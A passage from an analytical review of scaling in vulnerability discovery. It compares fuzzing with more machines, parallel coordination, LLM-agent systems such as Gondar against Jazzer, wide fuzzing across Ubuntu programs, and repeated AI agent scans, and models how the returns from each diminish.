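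The wording of the first law, "linearly more new species or less", covers Wireshark but not the point where libxml2's curve steepens. A line fitted to libxml2's first phase would have underestimated the second. This is a serious problem for extrapolation because libxml2 is also the only program that the researchers followed for more than a few days.

### How much a straight line proves

A mild power law also looks nearly straight over a few doublings, so the high R² values are hard to interpret without a comparison. The table shows the R² of a straight-line fit to returns that exactly follow the shape named on the left, with one data point per doubling. As before, s is the exponent in nˢ.

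| Actual returns | R² over 3 doublings | R² over 8 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to effort | 92% | 68% |
| Square root of effort (s = 0.5) | 98% | 88% |
| Mild power law (s = 0.15) | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Logarithmic | 100% | 100% |

The crash data from OSS-Fuzz cover only three doublings, a range over which even proportional returns would score 92%. The measured 98.8% counts against proportional returns, but it doesn't distinguish a logarithmic curve from a fairly strong power law. The vulnerability data are more useful because they cover eight doublings. Their score of 98.6% makes a square-root law unlikely, though a mild power law would score just as well.

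The R² doesn't show which way the points bend, either. A power law is easiest to recognise from the total number of bugs, but Böhme and Falk plot only the bugs beyond the first machine's. They posted their data in June 2020, so anyone can check the totals for a power law.

The two vulnerability results are also not independent. Under the rescaling, eight minutes on one machine is the same as one minute on eight machines, so the eight-minute curve is the last five doublings of the one-minute curve, replotted from zero.

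A bigger issue is that LibFuzzer stopped at the first crash, so each program could contribute at most one bug per run. The curves show how widely the time to a first crash varies among programs. They don't directly measure how much harder the second bug in a program is to find than the first, or the tenth than the ninth, which is the difficulty a company faces when it keeps fuzzing its own browser. The test-suite curve also depends on which 25 vulnerabilities Google picked, and it must eventually flatten because there are only 25 to find.

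Coverage is only a proxy for bugs, but the coverage curves don't have this defect, since a single run covers thousands of branches. They fit well for LibFuzzer, with an average R² across the test-suite programs of 98.1% for features and 96.9% for branches. The main exception was vorbis, an audio library.

The starting point also affects the results. OSS-Fuzz projects usually come with a seed corpus. When the researchers used these corpora, LibFuzzer often stopped finding new features soon after the start, which left nothing to measure, so they removed all the seeds. This was reasonable for studying how discovery slows down, but it means the OSS-Fuzz curves describe a search from scratch, a stage that a well-tested project passed long ago. An organisation deciding whether to buy more machines usually has a good corpus already, and on this evidence its returns could be much worse than logarithmic.

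Despite these limits, the study shows that in six-hour searches that started from nothing, returns on two different groups of programs were far below proportional and close to logarithmic. There is little evidence that this pattern would continue for another ten or twenty doublings.

### The attacker with five million machines

The paper's opening example contains an error. In this hypothetical, Google has stopped finding bugs in its software with 25,000 machines. It then runs its fuzzers on 100 times as many, 2.5 million, for a month, and finds and fixes five new critical bugs. Böhme and Falk write that, by their law, an attacker running the same fuzzers for a month on 5 million machines would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding an unknown critical bug, and one with 250 million machines would find five or fewer.

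A hundredfold increase is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 doublings. If these yielded five bugs, the rate was

5 ÷ 6.64 ≈ 0.75 bugs per doubling.

An attacker with twice Google's machines is one doubling further along and should expect to find 0.75 new bugs. If bugs turn up independently of each other, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 53%. The paper's 15% matches 1 ÷ 6.64, the rate if Google's extra machines had found one bug instead of five, so the five may have been left out of the calculation. The two halves of the example disagree, because at 0.15 bugs per doubling, the attacker with 250 million machines would find one bug, not five.

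Even 53% is probably too low. It treats the attacker as continuing Google's search from where it stopped, but the attacker in the example runs a separate one. After n inputs, Google has missed a bug of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker's 2n fresh inputs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)²ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives

(1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)³ⁿ,

and adding this up over all bugs gives S(3n) − S(n), the number of bugs that Google would have found by tripling its own effort. Tripling is 1.58 doublings, so the attacker should expect about 1.2 new bugs and has a 70% chance of finding at least one.

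By the same reasoning, an attacker with no more machines than Google would still expect to find 0.75 bugs that Google missed, because random searches miss different bugs. The correction hardly changes the result for the attacker with 250 million machines, who would still expect to find five. These figures are exact only for black-box fuzzers on a logarithmic curve. Still, the corrected example supports a rather different conclusion from the printed one. Under logarithmic returns, an attacker gains little from having a hundred times as many machines, relative to what they cost, but a defender who has spent a hundred times its budget is not safe from an attacker of equal size.

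### Later measurements of the curve

Böhme and Falk asked other researchers to test their laws with other fuzzers and measures. The closest thing to a replication is a 2024 paper that Böhme himself co-wrote, *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues ran AFL++, a successor to AFL, 30 times on each of five programs. Each run lasted a week, for a total of nearly three years of processor time. They started from AFL's standard seeds and recorded every 15 minutes which basic blocks (stretches of code that always run from beginning to end) the inputs had reached.

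They wanted to predict how fast a fuzzer will find new code later in a run. They observed that the discovery rate falls along a roughly straight line when rate and time are both plotted on logarithmic scales. This is the C/tᵅ pattern that Lohn and Jackson assumed for vulnerabilities, in which the total grows logarithmically only if α is exactly 1. For readelf, a tool for inspecting program files, total coverage also followed a nearly straight line on such a plot, which suggests a power law for that program.

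Liyanage and colleagues also tested a standard method from ecology, which assumes that the probability of each discovery stays fixed. On four of the five programs, it predicted far too little future discovery, often by a factor of ten or more, probably because the fuzzer's corpus grows as it runs, which changes those probabilities.

To correct for this, they cut each run into overlapping stretches and shuffled the records within each stretch. The shuffled records behave as if they came from a black-box fuzzer, so the usual estimates work on them. A line fitted to those estimates predicted the later rate at least ten times more accurately on four programs. This held for periods up to three times as long as the data used to fit the line, although no run lasted more than a week.

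Discovery rates differed so much between programs that a single law with one slope would describe neither FreeType nor gif2png well. Late in the week, AFL++ was typically finding about two new blocks an hour in FreeType, a font library, but about one every twelve hours in gif2png, a small image converter with only 700 blocks.

Shirai and colleagues summarise a seven-day experiment by the same group as showing roughly logarithmic coverage growth, so these data have been interpreted in more than one way. More recent work tends to support a power law. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) fitted six probability distributions to coverage data from seven programs in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*. The best fit was the Zipf–Mandelbrot distribution, a power law over ranks with an adjustment for the most common items.

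But its estimates of how much code the fuzzer could eventually reach were no more accurate than those of methods that assume no particular distribution.

All of this later work concerns coverage. It supports the claim that returns fall steeply but casts doubt on whether they are exactly logarithmic. The 2020 data remain the main evidence of this kind for bugs.

### Better fuzzers or more programs

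Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter what the results meant in practice, and printed some of the replies. Andrey Konovalov thought that finding new bugs faster would take a better fuzzer, not more copies of an existing one. Cornelius Aschermann objected that how hard a bug is to find isn't fixed. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of its inputs, for example, can reach more code with less computing, and Aschermann thought the savings could be orders of magnitude. Khaled Yakdan recommended better seed selection, mutations that preserve the structure of the input, and new kinds of feedback.

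Böhme and Falk agree, and compare improvements to compound interest. They write that even a small increase in the chance of discovery brings tremendous gains in the long run. This is hard to reconcile with their first law, because on a logarithmic curve a faster searcher gains only once, as in Anderson's example. A fuzzer that is 10% more likely to hit each bug gains 0.14 doublings, whether it runs on one machine or a million.

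Aschermann's point is stronger because it concerns much larger changes. Making a group of bugs a thousand times easier to find helps with those bugs as much as doubling the computing power about ten times, and it can expose some that the old fuzzer would practically never have found.

In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), the developers of Gondar, a system that uses language models to direct a search for flaws in Java programs, compare it with plain fuzzing on 53 harnesses. They report that fuzzing with 50 processors for 24 hours cost $3,264. With the most capable models, Gondar cost between $2,429 and $3,051 and produced working exploits for 37 to 41 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as that fuzzing run found. Gondar also had diminishing returns. With cheaper models it exploited 26 or 27 vulnerabilities, so using the most capable models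 yielded about 50% more exploits but cost 12 to 17 times as much.

Hamelin, a reader of the original study, expected roughly this pattern. In *Preprint survey*, Hamelin argues that a smarter fuzzer would escape the exponential growth in difficulty only for a while. Once it had found most of the bugs it could, the next one would again be exponentially harder to find. Hamelin calls this a losing arms race, but one that would uncover "a bunch more vulnerabilities" along the way.

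Chengyu Song highlighted the paper's advice to compare fuzzers by the time each needs to find the same bugs or reach the same coverage. The usual method, comparing coverage after a fixed time, can hide large differences. Nikolić and Jain (2024) note in *Fuzzing at Scale* that the best and worst fuzzers on Google's comparison service differ by only 20% to 30% on average. If returns are logarithmic, closing even that gap could require doubling the number of machines many times.

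Henk Poley drew the opposite lesson from the others, reasoning that if the first bugs in any program take little compute to find, then "fuzzing everything a little" should be worthwhile. Nikolić and Jain tried this on 5,467 Ubuntu programs. They ran two fuzzers for three days each on a 30-core machine, which gave each program an average of about 24 minutes per fuzzer. They found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, using less than one core-hour per bug.

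Their scheduler also shifted time towards programs where coverage was still growing. Such schedulers did up to 30% better than ones that gave every program an equal share of time, a gain about as large as the difference between a good fuzzer and a bad one.

Choosing where to search also helps projects that already fuzz continuously. *Raise or Check?* (2026) used past fuzzing data to predict where additional sessions would be productive. In its simulations, the best strategy needed about 92 sessions per vulnerability and several others needed around 180, so better targeting saved about as much as halving the price of a machine would.

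## Experiments with real machines and with better search methods

Böhme and Falk's extra machines were hypothetical. Real machines have to divide the work, share useful inputs and compete for the same disks and operating system. Several groups have measured how this affects performance, and one reports a net gain. Other researchers have worked on better search methods or searched programs that nobody had searched before, and these choices seem to matter more than any gains from parallel engineering so far.

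### Duplicated work and shared seeds

Böhme and Falk ran one preliminary test on up to 32 real machines. They compared black-box fuzzers, greybox fuzzers that each kept a private corpus, and greybox fuzzers that shared one corpus. For each group, they counted the branches its members covered between them. Without a shared corpus, 32 greybox fuzzers scaled little better than 32 black-box ones. Coverage still rose each time the number of machines doubled, but much more slowly than with a shared corpus.

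The toy program that crashes on "bad!" shows how much the speedup from extra machines depends on sharing progress. One greybox fuzzer needs about 10,240 inputs to find the crash. If 32 machines share every success immediately, they advance through the four characters together, and each machine runs only about 320 inputs. If they share nothing, each machine must find all four characters alone, and the search ends when the first one finishes, after about 2,500 inputs per machine on average. The 32 machines are then only about four times as fast as one.

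Machines that share seeds may all choose the same promising one to mutate, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) call a task conflict in *UniFuzz*, an early version of the UltraFuzz paper. *Facilitating Parallel Fuzzing with mutually-exclusive Task Distribution* (2021) reports experiments in which two copies of AFL ran side by side for 24 hours on four programs. The longer the copies ran, the more their work overlapped, and there were some seeds that neither copy worked on. After simulating different amounts of overlap, the researchers concluded that it slows the growth of coverage, even though mutation is random and a second round on a good seed could find what the first one missed. They attribute the slowdown to AFL already giving a promising seed enough mutations in one round to find most of what it can lead to.

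Improvements that work on one core can disappear on several. *EnFuzz* (2018) compares the original AFL with several other fuzzers. In parallel mode, with four threads on four cores, AFL did better than the others on almost every program, the opposite of the single-core result. One likely reason is that copies of an improved fuzzer all use the same rule to choose seeds, and so choose the same ones. EnFuzz instead runs a mixture of different fuzzers. The mixture did better than parallel AFL on the same hardware when its fuzzers shared a pool of seeds, which let each build on what the others had found, but worse when they didn't.

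A newer approach is to give each machine its own part of the target. *DynamiQ* (Yan, Murray and colleagues, 2025) groups functions that call one another and assigns each group to one fuzzer. It periodically redraws the groups, taking into account how much code remains uncovered and where progress has stalled. Redrawing matters because most of a program's functions stop yielding new coverage early. In a test on libpng, an image library, 95% of the tracked functions yielded none after the first six hours.

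Yan and colleagues compared their fuzzer with five other parallel fuzzers on 18 targets, using more than 40 years of processor time. Its coverage was 8% to 20% higher on average, depending on which fuzzer it was compared with. It found eight distinct bugs in 24 hours, while each of the others found three to five. These gains are useful, but the researchers were testing their own system and the bug counts are small. The gains are also similar in size to the difference between good and bad fuzzers on a single core. Nobody working in this area reports that better coordination finds ten times as many bugs.

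Coordination can itself take a lot of time. An earlier system that also divided programs by function needed eight hours to split up harfbuzz, a text-layout library with about 7,000 functions, so it could hardly keep its assignments up to date. Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in *µFUZZ*. Fuzzers follow an outdated strategy if they exchange information too rarely, but they spend much of their time exchanging it if they do so too often.

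### Contention on a busy machine

Fuzzers on the same machine also slow each other down, even when they don't duplicate work. Every test run makes requests to the operating system, such as to start a process or open a file. The kernel protects its internal records with locks, and a core that needs a lock held by another core must wait. The delay hardly matters on four cores, but *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) lists these locks among the main obstacles to running current fuzzers on many cores.

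*Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (2019) cites 2017 measurements by Xu and colleagues. The number of inputs the fuzzers ran stopped rising at 15 cores, fell at 30 and collapsed at 120. Opening and closing the input files roughly halved the speed, and exchanging seeds roughly halved it again. Xu and colleagues then replaced the slow operations with new ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, this made AFL 6.1 to 28.9 times faster on 120 cores, so the ordinary version had been wasting at least five-sixths of the hardware. LibFuzzer's speedup ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 736.

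Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in their tests. In some cases, running 128 cores did worse than running 64 and leaving another 64 idle. Böhme and Falk had left a fifth of their cores unused to avoid such interference.

These losses can be much larger than the gain from a new mutation strategy, and anyone who plans a search from the number of cores alone will overestimate how much it will find. Better software or more separate machines can remove most of the losses. The losses reduce the number of inputs that a given amount of money buys, which moves a search back along its discovery curve, but they do not explain why the curve flattens.

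### UltraFuzz's speed-up

Zhou and colleagues designed UltraFuzz to avoid duplicated work and slow exchanges between fuzzers. A central scheduler ranks all seeds and gives the next one to whichever fuzzer requests work. When too many new seeds arrive, some cores temporarily switch from fuzzing to removing duplicates. In tests on 12 programs with up to 128 cores, coordination took about 0.4% of the cores' time on average.

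Zhou and colleagues compared UltraFuzz with a single AFL process that ran for the same number of core-hours, so 128 core-hours meant 128 hours on one core. UltraFuzz found on average 1.09 times as many paths at 4 core-hours and 1.28 times as many at 128, although the single process should have had a slight advantage because it had nothing to coordinate. They call this superlinear acceleration, meaning that a hundred cores do more than a hundred times the work of one.

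Three programs account for much of the average. At 128 core-hours, UltraFuzz found 1.6 to 1.9 times as many paths as the single process in each of those three. The median ratio across all programs was about 1.14, and the single process found more paths in two programs. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by the way AFL allocates mutations. When mutating a seed leads to a new path, AFL doubles the number of further mutations it will try on that seed. If two seeds could lead to the same new path, a single process works on them in turn, and the path is no longer new when it reaches the second, so only the first seed gets the doubling. Two machines can work on the seeds at the same time, so both get it. On readelf, UltraFuzz made 1,501 such doublings in 32 core-hours, and the single process made 544.

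If this is right, the result is due more to how AFL searches than to parallel computing. One machine can imitate 128 machines by dividing its time among their tasks, and the total computing time is the same apart from hardware effects such as processor cache size. So 128 machines can be much more than 128 times as fast as one machine only if the one machine isn't using the best search method. A single process with a more generous bonus rule should therefore be able to close most of the gap.

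On libxml, UltraFuzz ran about four times as many inputs as AFL did in the same number of core-hours, which also suggests a weak baseline. A bonus changes which seeds a core works on but does not make the core four times faster, so the single process probably spent much of its time on slow inputs.

A constant speed-up moves a fuzzer further along its curve without changing the curve's shape, so it would not threaten Böhme and Falk's law, although Zhou and colleagues think their speed-up might. Their data contain a better challenge to the law, which they do not discuss. The table shows the total number of paths that UltraFuzz found across all 12 programs.

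| Core-hours | Paths found | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28,747 | |
| 8 | 35,446 | 23% |
| 16 | 43,915 | 24% |
| 32 | 55,741 | 27% |
| 64 | 69,105 | 24% |
| 128 | 84,468 | 22% |

Each doubling of core-hours multiplied the total number of paths by about 1.24, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.31. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling would have added about 6,700 paths, as the first one did, and the total at 128 core-hours would have been about 62,000. With a single AFL process, the total grew by an average of about 20% per doubling, so parallelism is not the main reason for the curve's shape.

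These results call for caution. What AFL calls paths are the seeds in its corpus, and Böhme and Falk point out that their number can depend on the order in which the fuzzer finds them. The total also combines very different programs. The last doubling added 30 paths in re2, a text-search library, and 4,620 in freetype. Neither path counts nor crash counts measure the number of bugs. UltraFuzz found 689 distinct crashes in one C++ library and AFL found 80, but Zhou and colleagues list only seven vulnerabilities there, all stack overflows in the same source file. Even so, this is one of the few data sets from real parallel machines, and it fits a mild power law better than a logarithm.

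### Moving along a curve and replacing it

Adding machines lets a search test more inputs, and avoiding duplicated work makes more of those inputs useful. Both move the searcher further along the same discovery curve.

A better search method changes the chance that an input triggers a given bug. On a logarithmic curve, a small improvement across all bugs brings only a one-off gain, as in Anderson's example. But a method that raises the chance for some bugs from practically zero to an ordinary level changes the curve itself, and can find bugs that no affordable number of machines would have found with the old method.

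*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, the paper on the Gondar system, describes a back door that the organisers of a security competition planted in Jenkins, a widely used automation server. The program runs a system command from a web request only if the request contains a particular header whose value has the same hash as the phrase "breakin the law". A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a text, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole code. A fuzzer that finds 14 of the 15 characters therefore gets no signal that it is close.

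Guessing a 15-character phrase blindly takes about 256¹⁵, or 10³⁶, inputs. Reaching that number from a single input takes 120 doublings, and a hundred times as many machines provides fewer than seven. A language model can read the phrase in the source code and copy it into the request.

### Thirty-three times the computing

Gondar's developers belong to Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automated bug-finding run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Before testing their own system, they tested how much more computing power would improve an existing one. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* summarizes the experiment, and their paper gives the details.

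The existing system was Jazzer, a greybox fuzzer for Java based on LibFuzzer. Java prevents most memory errors, so the benchmark consists of other flaws. Typically, text from an attacker ends up in a system command or in a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. Such flaws occur where a program calls a sensitive function, a place the developers call a sink. To demonstrate a flaw, a fuzzer has to produce an input that reaches the sink and makes the call do something harmful, which one of Jazzer's sanitizers detects.

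The benchmark has 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. Nineteen come from public records, 20 come from the competition, and the developers planted the other 15. The first Jazzer run used three cores for 12 hours on each harness. The second used 50 cores for 24 hours on each, about 33 times as many core-hours, and took more than seven years of processor time in total.

Each run exploited eight vulnerabilities. The larger run reached 29 of the 54 vulnerable sinks, compared with 26 for the smaller run, but exploited none of the additional three. It never reached 25 sinks (46%) and reached 21 (39%) without triggering the vulnerability.

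A 33-fold increase is about five doublings. In Böhme and Falk's study, LibFuzzer found roughly one more vulnerability per doubling on Google's test suite. At that rate, the larger Jazzer run would have found about five more, and the chance of finding none would have been below 1%. Jazzer's curve was therefore clearly flatter than LibFuzzer's. It may not have been completely flat, because at 0.3 vulnerabilities per doubling, a run like this would still find nothing new about a fifth of the time.

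Jazzer's coverage had stopped growing long before the end, reaching 95% of its final level within 15 minutes on half of the targets and within six hours on 70%. The developers examined the 21 vulnerabilities that Jazzer had reached but not exploited, and attributed 18 to complicated conditions, such as requiring an archive and its contents both to be valid. In two other cases the fuzzer's feedback did not cover inputs as long as the exploit required, and in the last case there was no feedback. Team Atlanta conclude that the gap was semantic rather than a lack of resources.

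The title of their post is broader than the evidence, though. The larger run started with an empty corpus for any harness that had no stored corpus in Google's fuzzing service. Many of the vulnerabilities that Jazzer never reached require a valid archive, XML document or other structured file, and a few ordinary sample files might have helped it reach some of them. According to the paper, the larger run also used Jazzer's default settings, while the smaller one was configured to find as many vulnerabilities as possible, so the amount of computing may not have been the only difference. The counts also appear to come from one run of each kind.

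### Adding agents to the fuzzer

Gondar first lists the sinks in each program, 8,262 across the benchmark. It then discards sinks that only receive constant values, that the harness cannot reach, or that a language model judges harmless. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model, 383 sinks remained, including 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones.

For each remaining sink, one agent reads the functions between the harness and the sink, then writes a short Python script that generates an input. A debugger shows how far the input got, and the agent tries again. Once an input reaches the sink, a second agent tries to turn it into an exploit. Meanwhile, Jazzer runs on three cores for 12 hours, as in the smaller run, and the agents and the fuzzer exchange inputs.

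| Searcher | Vulnerabilities exploited | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer, steered towards the vulnerable sinks | 12 | $98 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | $148 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |

GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gondar with GLM-5 exploited more than four times as many vulnerabilities as the larger Jazzer run and cost about an eighth as much.

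The fuzzer was still useful, as seven vulnerabilities were found only when the agents and Jazzer worked together. In ZooKeeper, a program for coordinating servers, an agent produced archives that were almost a working exploit, and Jazzer's random changes made them work. When the developers removed the agent that finds ways to reach sinks, the number that Gondar reached with GPT-5 fell from 42 to 29. When they removed the agent that writes exploits, the number exploited fell from 37 to 18.

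Spending more on Gondar also had sharply diminishing returns. Switching from GPT-OSS-120B to GLM-5 produced six more exploits, at an extra cost of about $41 each. Switching from GLM-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro produced another six, but for an extra $2,659, or about $443 each. The average cost per exploit, about $11 with GLM-5 and $74 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, understates how much these additional exploits cost. Together, the seven models that the developers tried exploited 43 vulnerabilities, only two more than the best model did alone. None exploited the other eleven, mostly because of complicated file formats.

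These figures compare different models. They do not show how one model would perform with more time or more attempts, because the developers gave Jazzer a larger budget but never did the same for Gondar.

### How much of the gain comes from the method

Gondar's developers argue that it succeeds because it divides the problem into steps, not because of the raw ability of the language models. Their evidence is the performance of a plain agent with the same Gemini model, which exploited 16 vulnerabilities. The agent had the source code, a tool for running inputs and even the location of the vulnerable sink, but no fuzzer and no separate steps.

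This alone proves little, because the plain agent spent about $19 on the model and Gondar about $2,954. Gondar had many more sinks to examine, but even per sink it spent about 24 times as much. The results with cheap models are more convincing. With GPT-OSS-120B, Gondar spent about seven cents per sink, less than the plain agent's 34 cents, and still exploited 29 vulnerabilities. At least in this benchmark, the design clearly matters. The larger model also helps, though not in proportion to its price.

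Gondar's developers tested it on a benchmark they had put together themselves, which contains only the kind of flaw Gondar looks for. They planted more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities, and another 20 came from a competition for which they had built an earlier version of Gondar. Reviewers for a leading security conference accepted the paper but objected that Jazzer was the only fuzzer in the comparison. A fuzzer designed to follow the grammar of XML or the structure of an archive would probably have done better than Jazzer.

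A language model may also have seen some of the public vulnerabilities in its training data. The developers classify 32 of the 54 as free of this risk, because they planted the flaws themselves or the organisers never published them. The developers found no sign of memorised exploits in the agents' logs.

The best outside evidence comes from the competition's final, where DARPA chose the programs and scored the results. The early version of Gondar found seven planted vulnerabilities and three previously unknown ones in real Java projects, including PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files. This supports the claim that the method works on unfamiliar software, but it does not confirm the size of the advantage over Jazzer, which depends on the benchmark.

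Still, a fivefold difference in exploits is hard to attribute to these choices alone. In this experiment, doubling the amount of computing five times added no exploits, while changing the method added 21 for $50 of calls to a cheap model. Any realistic number of extra Jazzer machines seems unlikely to have matched that.

### Spreading the effort over thousands of programs

Another way to avoid diminishing returns is to switch to a different program once new bugs become rare. Nikolić and Jain, who fuzzed 5,467 Ubuntu programs, distinguish "deep" fuzzing, which concentrates on a few important targets, from "wide" fuzzing, which divides the same amount of computing among many. They expect wide fuzzing to need less computing per bug, because the first bugs in a program are the easiest to find.

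Suppose one unit of effort finds 10 bugs in a fresh program and each doubling of effort finds 10 more. Then 32 units spent on one program find 60 bugs, while one unit spent on each of 32 similar programs finds 320 in total.

Nikolić and Jain's own search found 4,908 bugs in about 4,300 core-hours. The larger Jazzer run used about 15 times as many core-hours and found eight vulnerabilities. The results are not directly comparable, since Jazzer had only 54 known flaws to find and Nikolić and Jain counted bugs of any kind, including many that may be useless to an attacker. But they show how much the number of bugs found per core-hour can depend on where the computing time is used.

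The bugs came from only about 12% of the programs, with an average of seven in each. The fuzzers found nothing in the rest in the short time available, so a fresh program does not necessarily have bugs that are easy to find.

Nikolić and Jain's scheduler divides the time into short slices. At the start of each slice, it pauses the program that has been running longest and resumes another. In effect, it moves computing time from programs whose coverage growth has slowed to those whose coverage is still growing quickly.

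The value of searching many programs depends on what the searcher wants. The maintainers of a Linux distribution are glad to fix bugs in any of its packages, and a criminal who will attack anyone may be almost as flexible. But an intruder who needs a way into a particular browser gains nothing from bugs in other programs. Nikolić and Jain accept that a few critical components need deep fuzzing, because a brief search misses the difficult bugs.

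Once a fuzzer has been through all 5,467 programs, it has to return to ones whose easiest bugs it has already found. From then on, returns diminish across the whole collection just as they do on a single program.

A new search method partly renews the supply of easily found bugs, because bugs that are hard for one method to find may be easy for another. In a longer campaign, Yan and colleagues found nine new bugs in widely used libraries, including SQLite, FreeType and harfbuzz, which others had already tested heavily. Their fuzzer differed from its predecessors mainly in how it divided the work. An agent that reads source code differs from a fuzzer much more, so it may easily find bugs in programs where another month of fuzzing would find almost none.

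## Running the same AI agent many times

When an AI agent searches the same program again, with the same model and prompt, it usually reports some bugs that the last run missed. Repeating a run requires no design work, and several groups have measured what it yields. A second run is often worthwhile, but later runs add less and less. How quickly the gains shrink depends on how open-ended the agent's task is.

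### Why identical runs differ

Language models choose words partly at random. One different word early in a run can lead the agent to open a different file, and a hundred commands later it may have read largely different code than it did in another run.

Even two runs that read the same code can disagree. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that turns the patches for past vulnerabilities into search rules. The rules pick out suspicious places in a program, and a small model, GPT-5 mini, judges whether each one is a real flaw. The list of suspicious places is the same every time, so any difference between runs comes from the model's judgement. On Pillow, a Python image library, the model gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 93.1% of the 8,115 places on the list.

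When one of the remaining verdicts flipped between runs, others in the same batch tended to flip too. The system gave the model its entries in 1,345 small batches, each from a single file, and the 509 entries that the model judged to be flaws in some runs and harmless in others came from only 153 of those batches. A single different judgement may therefore add or remove several findings at once.

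Open-ended tasks leave more room for chance. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compares models on web plugins with known flaws, and no model gave consistent results over three identical rounds. Several had close to an even chance of finding the known flaw.

The combined reports from several runs include false reports as well as real bugs. They are also a poor measure of completeness, because the agent may miss most of the program's bugs in every run. A run that produces 60% of the combined reports may therefore have found only a small share of the bugs in the program.

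### Splitting the code or repeating the scan

Paina and colleagues built their benchmark from 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They collected 2,457 bugs that were present then and that maintainers fixed during the next 18 months. Agents search the old code without seeing its later history, and a language model compares their reports with the collected bugs. Recall is the share of those bugs that the reports match.

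Most of these are ordinary bugs, such as a wrong calculation or an empty input that the code doesn't handle. All three languages are also memory-safe, which prevents the memory errors behind many of the most dangerous flaws in C programs. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how repeated runs behave than of how many exploitable flaws they would find.

When an agent audited a whole project in one session, it found very few of the known bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 findings across all 20 projects, about four per project, and recovered 0.6% of the known bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, reported 65 findings and recovered 0.9%. The agents stopped after a handful of reports, even though some of these projects have hundreds of files.

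The researchers then divided the code into 740 passes, between 5 and 90 per project, and ran a separate session for each. The largest and most connected files got their own passes, and the rest were grouped by directory. Each session could still open any file in the project, and it received a description of the project and extracts from the functions that call its files or that its files call. This raised recall about tenfold. Most of the gain came from the division itself, since sessions given only a bare prompt and a list of files recovered 5.3% of the bugs with Sonnet and 5.8% with Luna.

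In the same study, five full scans with another model, Muse Spark 1.3, together found 26.7% of the bugs, compared with an average of 15.9% for a single scan.

| Change | Cost | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, from one session per project to 740 passes | $94 to $421 (× 4.5) | 0.6% to 7.9% (× 13) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from one session per project to 740 passes | $1 to $15 (× 15) | 0.9% to 7.6% (× 8) |
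| Muse Spark 1.3, from one full scan to five | $164 to $820 (× 5) | 15.9% to 26.7% (× 1.7) |

For a similar increase in spending, splitting Sonnet's work across sessions multiplied recall by 13, while repeating Muse Spark's scans multiplied it by 1.7. The sessions in a split scan examine different files, so they rarely duplicate each other's work, while repeated scans go over the same files again. Once every file has had a session devoted to it, splitting the work further reaches no new code, and any more spending has to go into examining files again or for longer.

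Repeating a scan can still be a good use of money. The best single scan in the study, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, recovered 20.8% of the bugs for $1,185. Five Muse Spark scans together recovered more bugs and cost about $365 less.

### A long tail of rare findings

Paina and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times at the same settings. Each scan reported an average of 2,636 distinct findings. The first five scans together reported 5,689, and all ten reported 7,472. On average, 57% of the findings in one scan also appeared in any other given scan. For Muse Spark, the average overlap was 63%, and five scans together reported 15,233 distinct findings.

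They fitted three probability models to the number of findings that appeared in exactly one scan, exactly two, and so on. The model that gives every finding the same probability of appearing in a scan failed completely, because it cannot produce both a large group of findings that nearly every scan reports and a large group that only one scan reports. The beta-binomial model, which lets the probability vary across a limited pool of findings, fit better but still badly. Only the stable-beta model, which assumes an unlimited supply of rare findings, was consistent with the data.

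| Fitted value | GPT-5.6 Luna (10 scans) | Muse Spark 1.3 (5 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass α, the expected findings in one scan | 2,644 | 7,772 |
| Concentration c | 0.254 | 0.172 |
| Discount σ | 0.287 | 0.263 |

A discount of zero would mean logarithmic returns. Both estimates are clearly above zero, so the union grows in the long run as a power law with an exponent of about 0.26 to 0.29. Doubling the number of scans then adds 20% to 22% to the union.

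The parameters also predict what each scan adds. The first finds α, and scan n then finds

(n − 2 + c + σ) ÷ (n − 1 + c)

times as many new things as the scan before it. For Luna this gives 2,644 findings from the first scan, 1,141 new ones from the second, 780 from the third and 295 from the tenth. The predicted total after ten scans matches the observed 7,472 almost exactly. If the pattern held, the hundredth scan would add about 55 findings, and a hundred scans together would report about 16,700, roughly six times as many as one.

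In the measured range, returns were better than the long-run exponent suggests. Going from five Luna scans to ten raised the total by 31% rather than 22%, because the growth per doubling starts above its long-run rate and falls toward it slowly. A simple power law fitted to the first few scans would therefore overestimate what the hundredth would add. Ten scans are also only a little over three doublings, so the data provide little evidence about whether scans would keep turning up rare findings through the thousandth.

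### Ten scans of Pillow

The IBM system produced a shorter tail of rarely reported findings. In ten runs on Pillow, Wu and colleagues counted between 125 and 147 findings per run and 243 distinct findings across all ten. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. Averaged over every possible order of the runs, the second run added 32 new findings and the third added 18.

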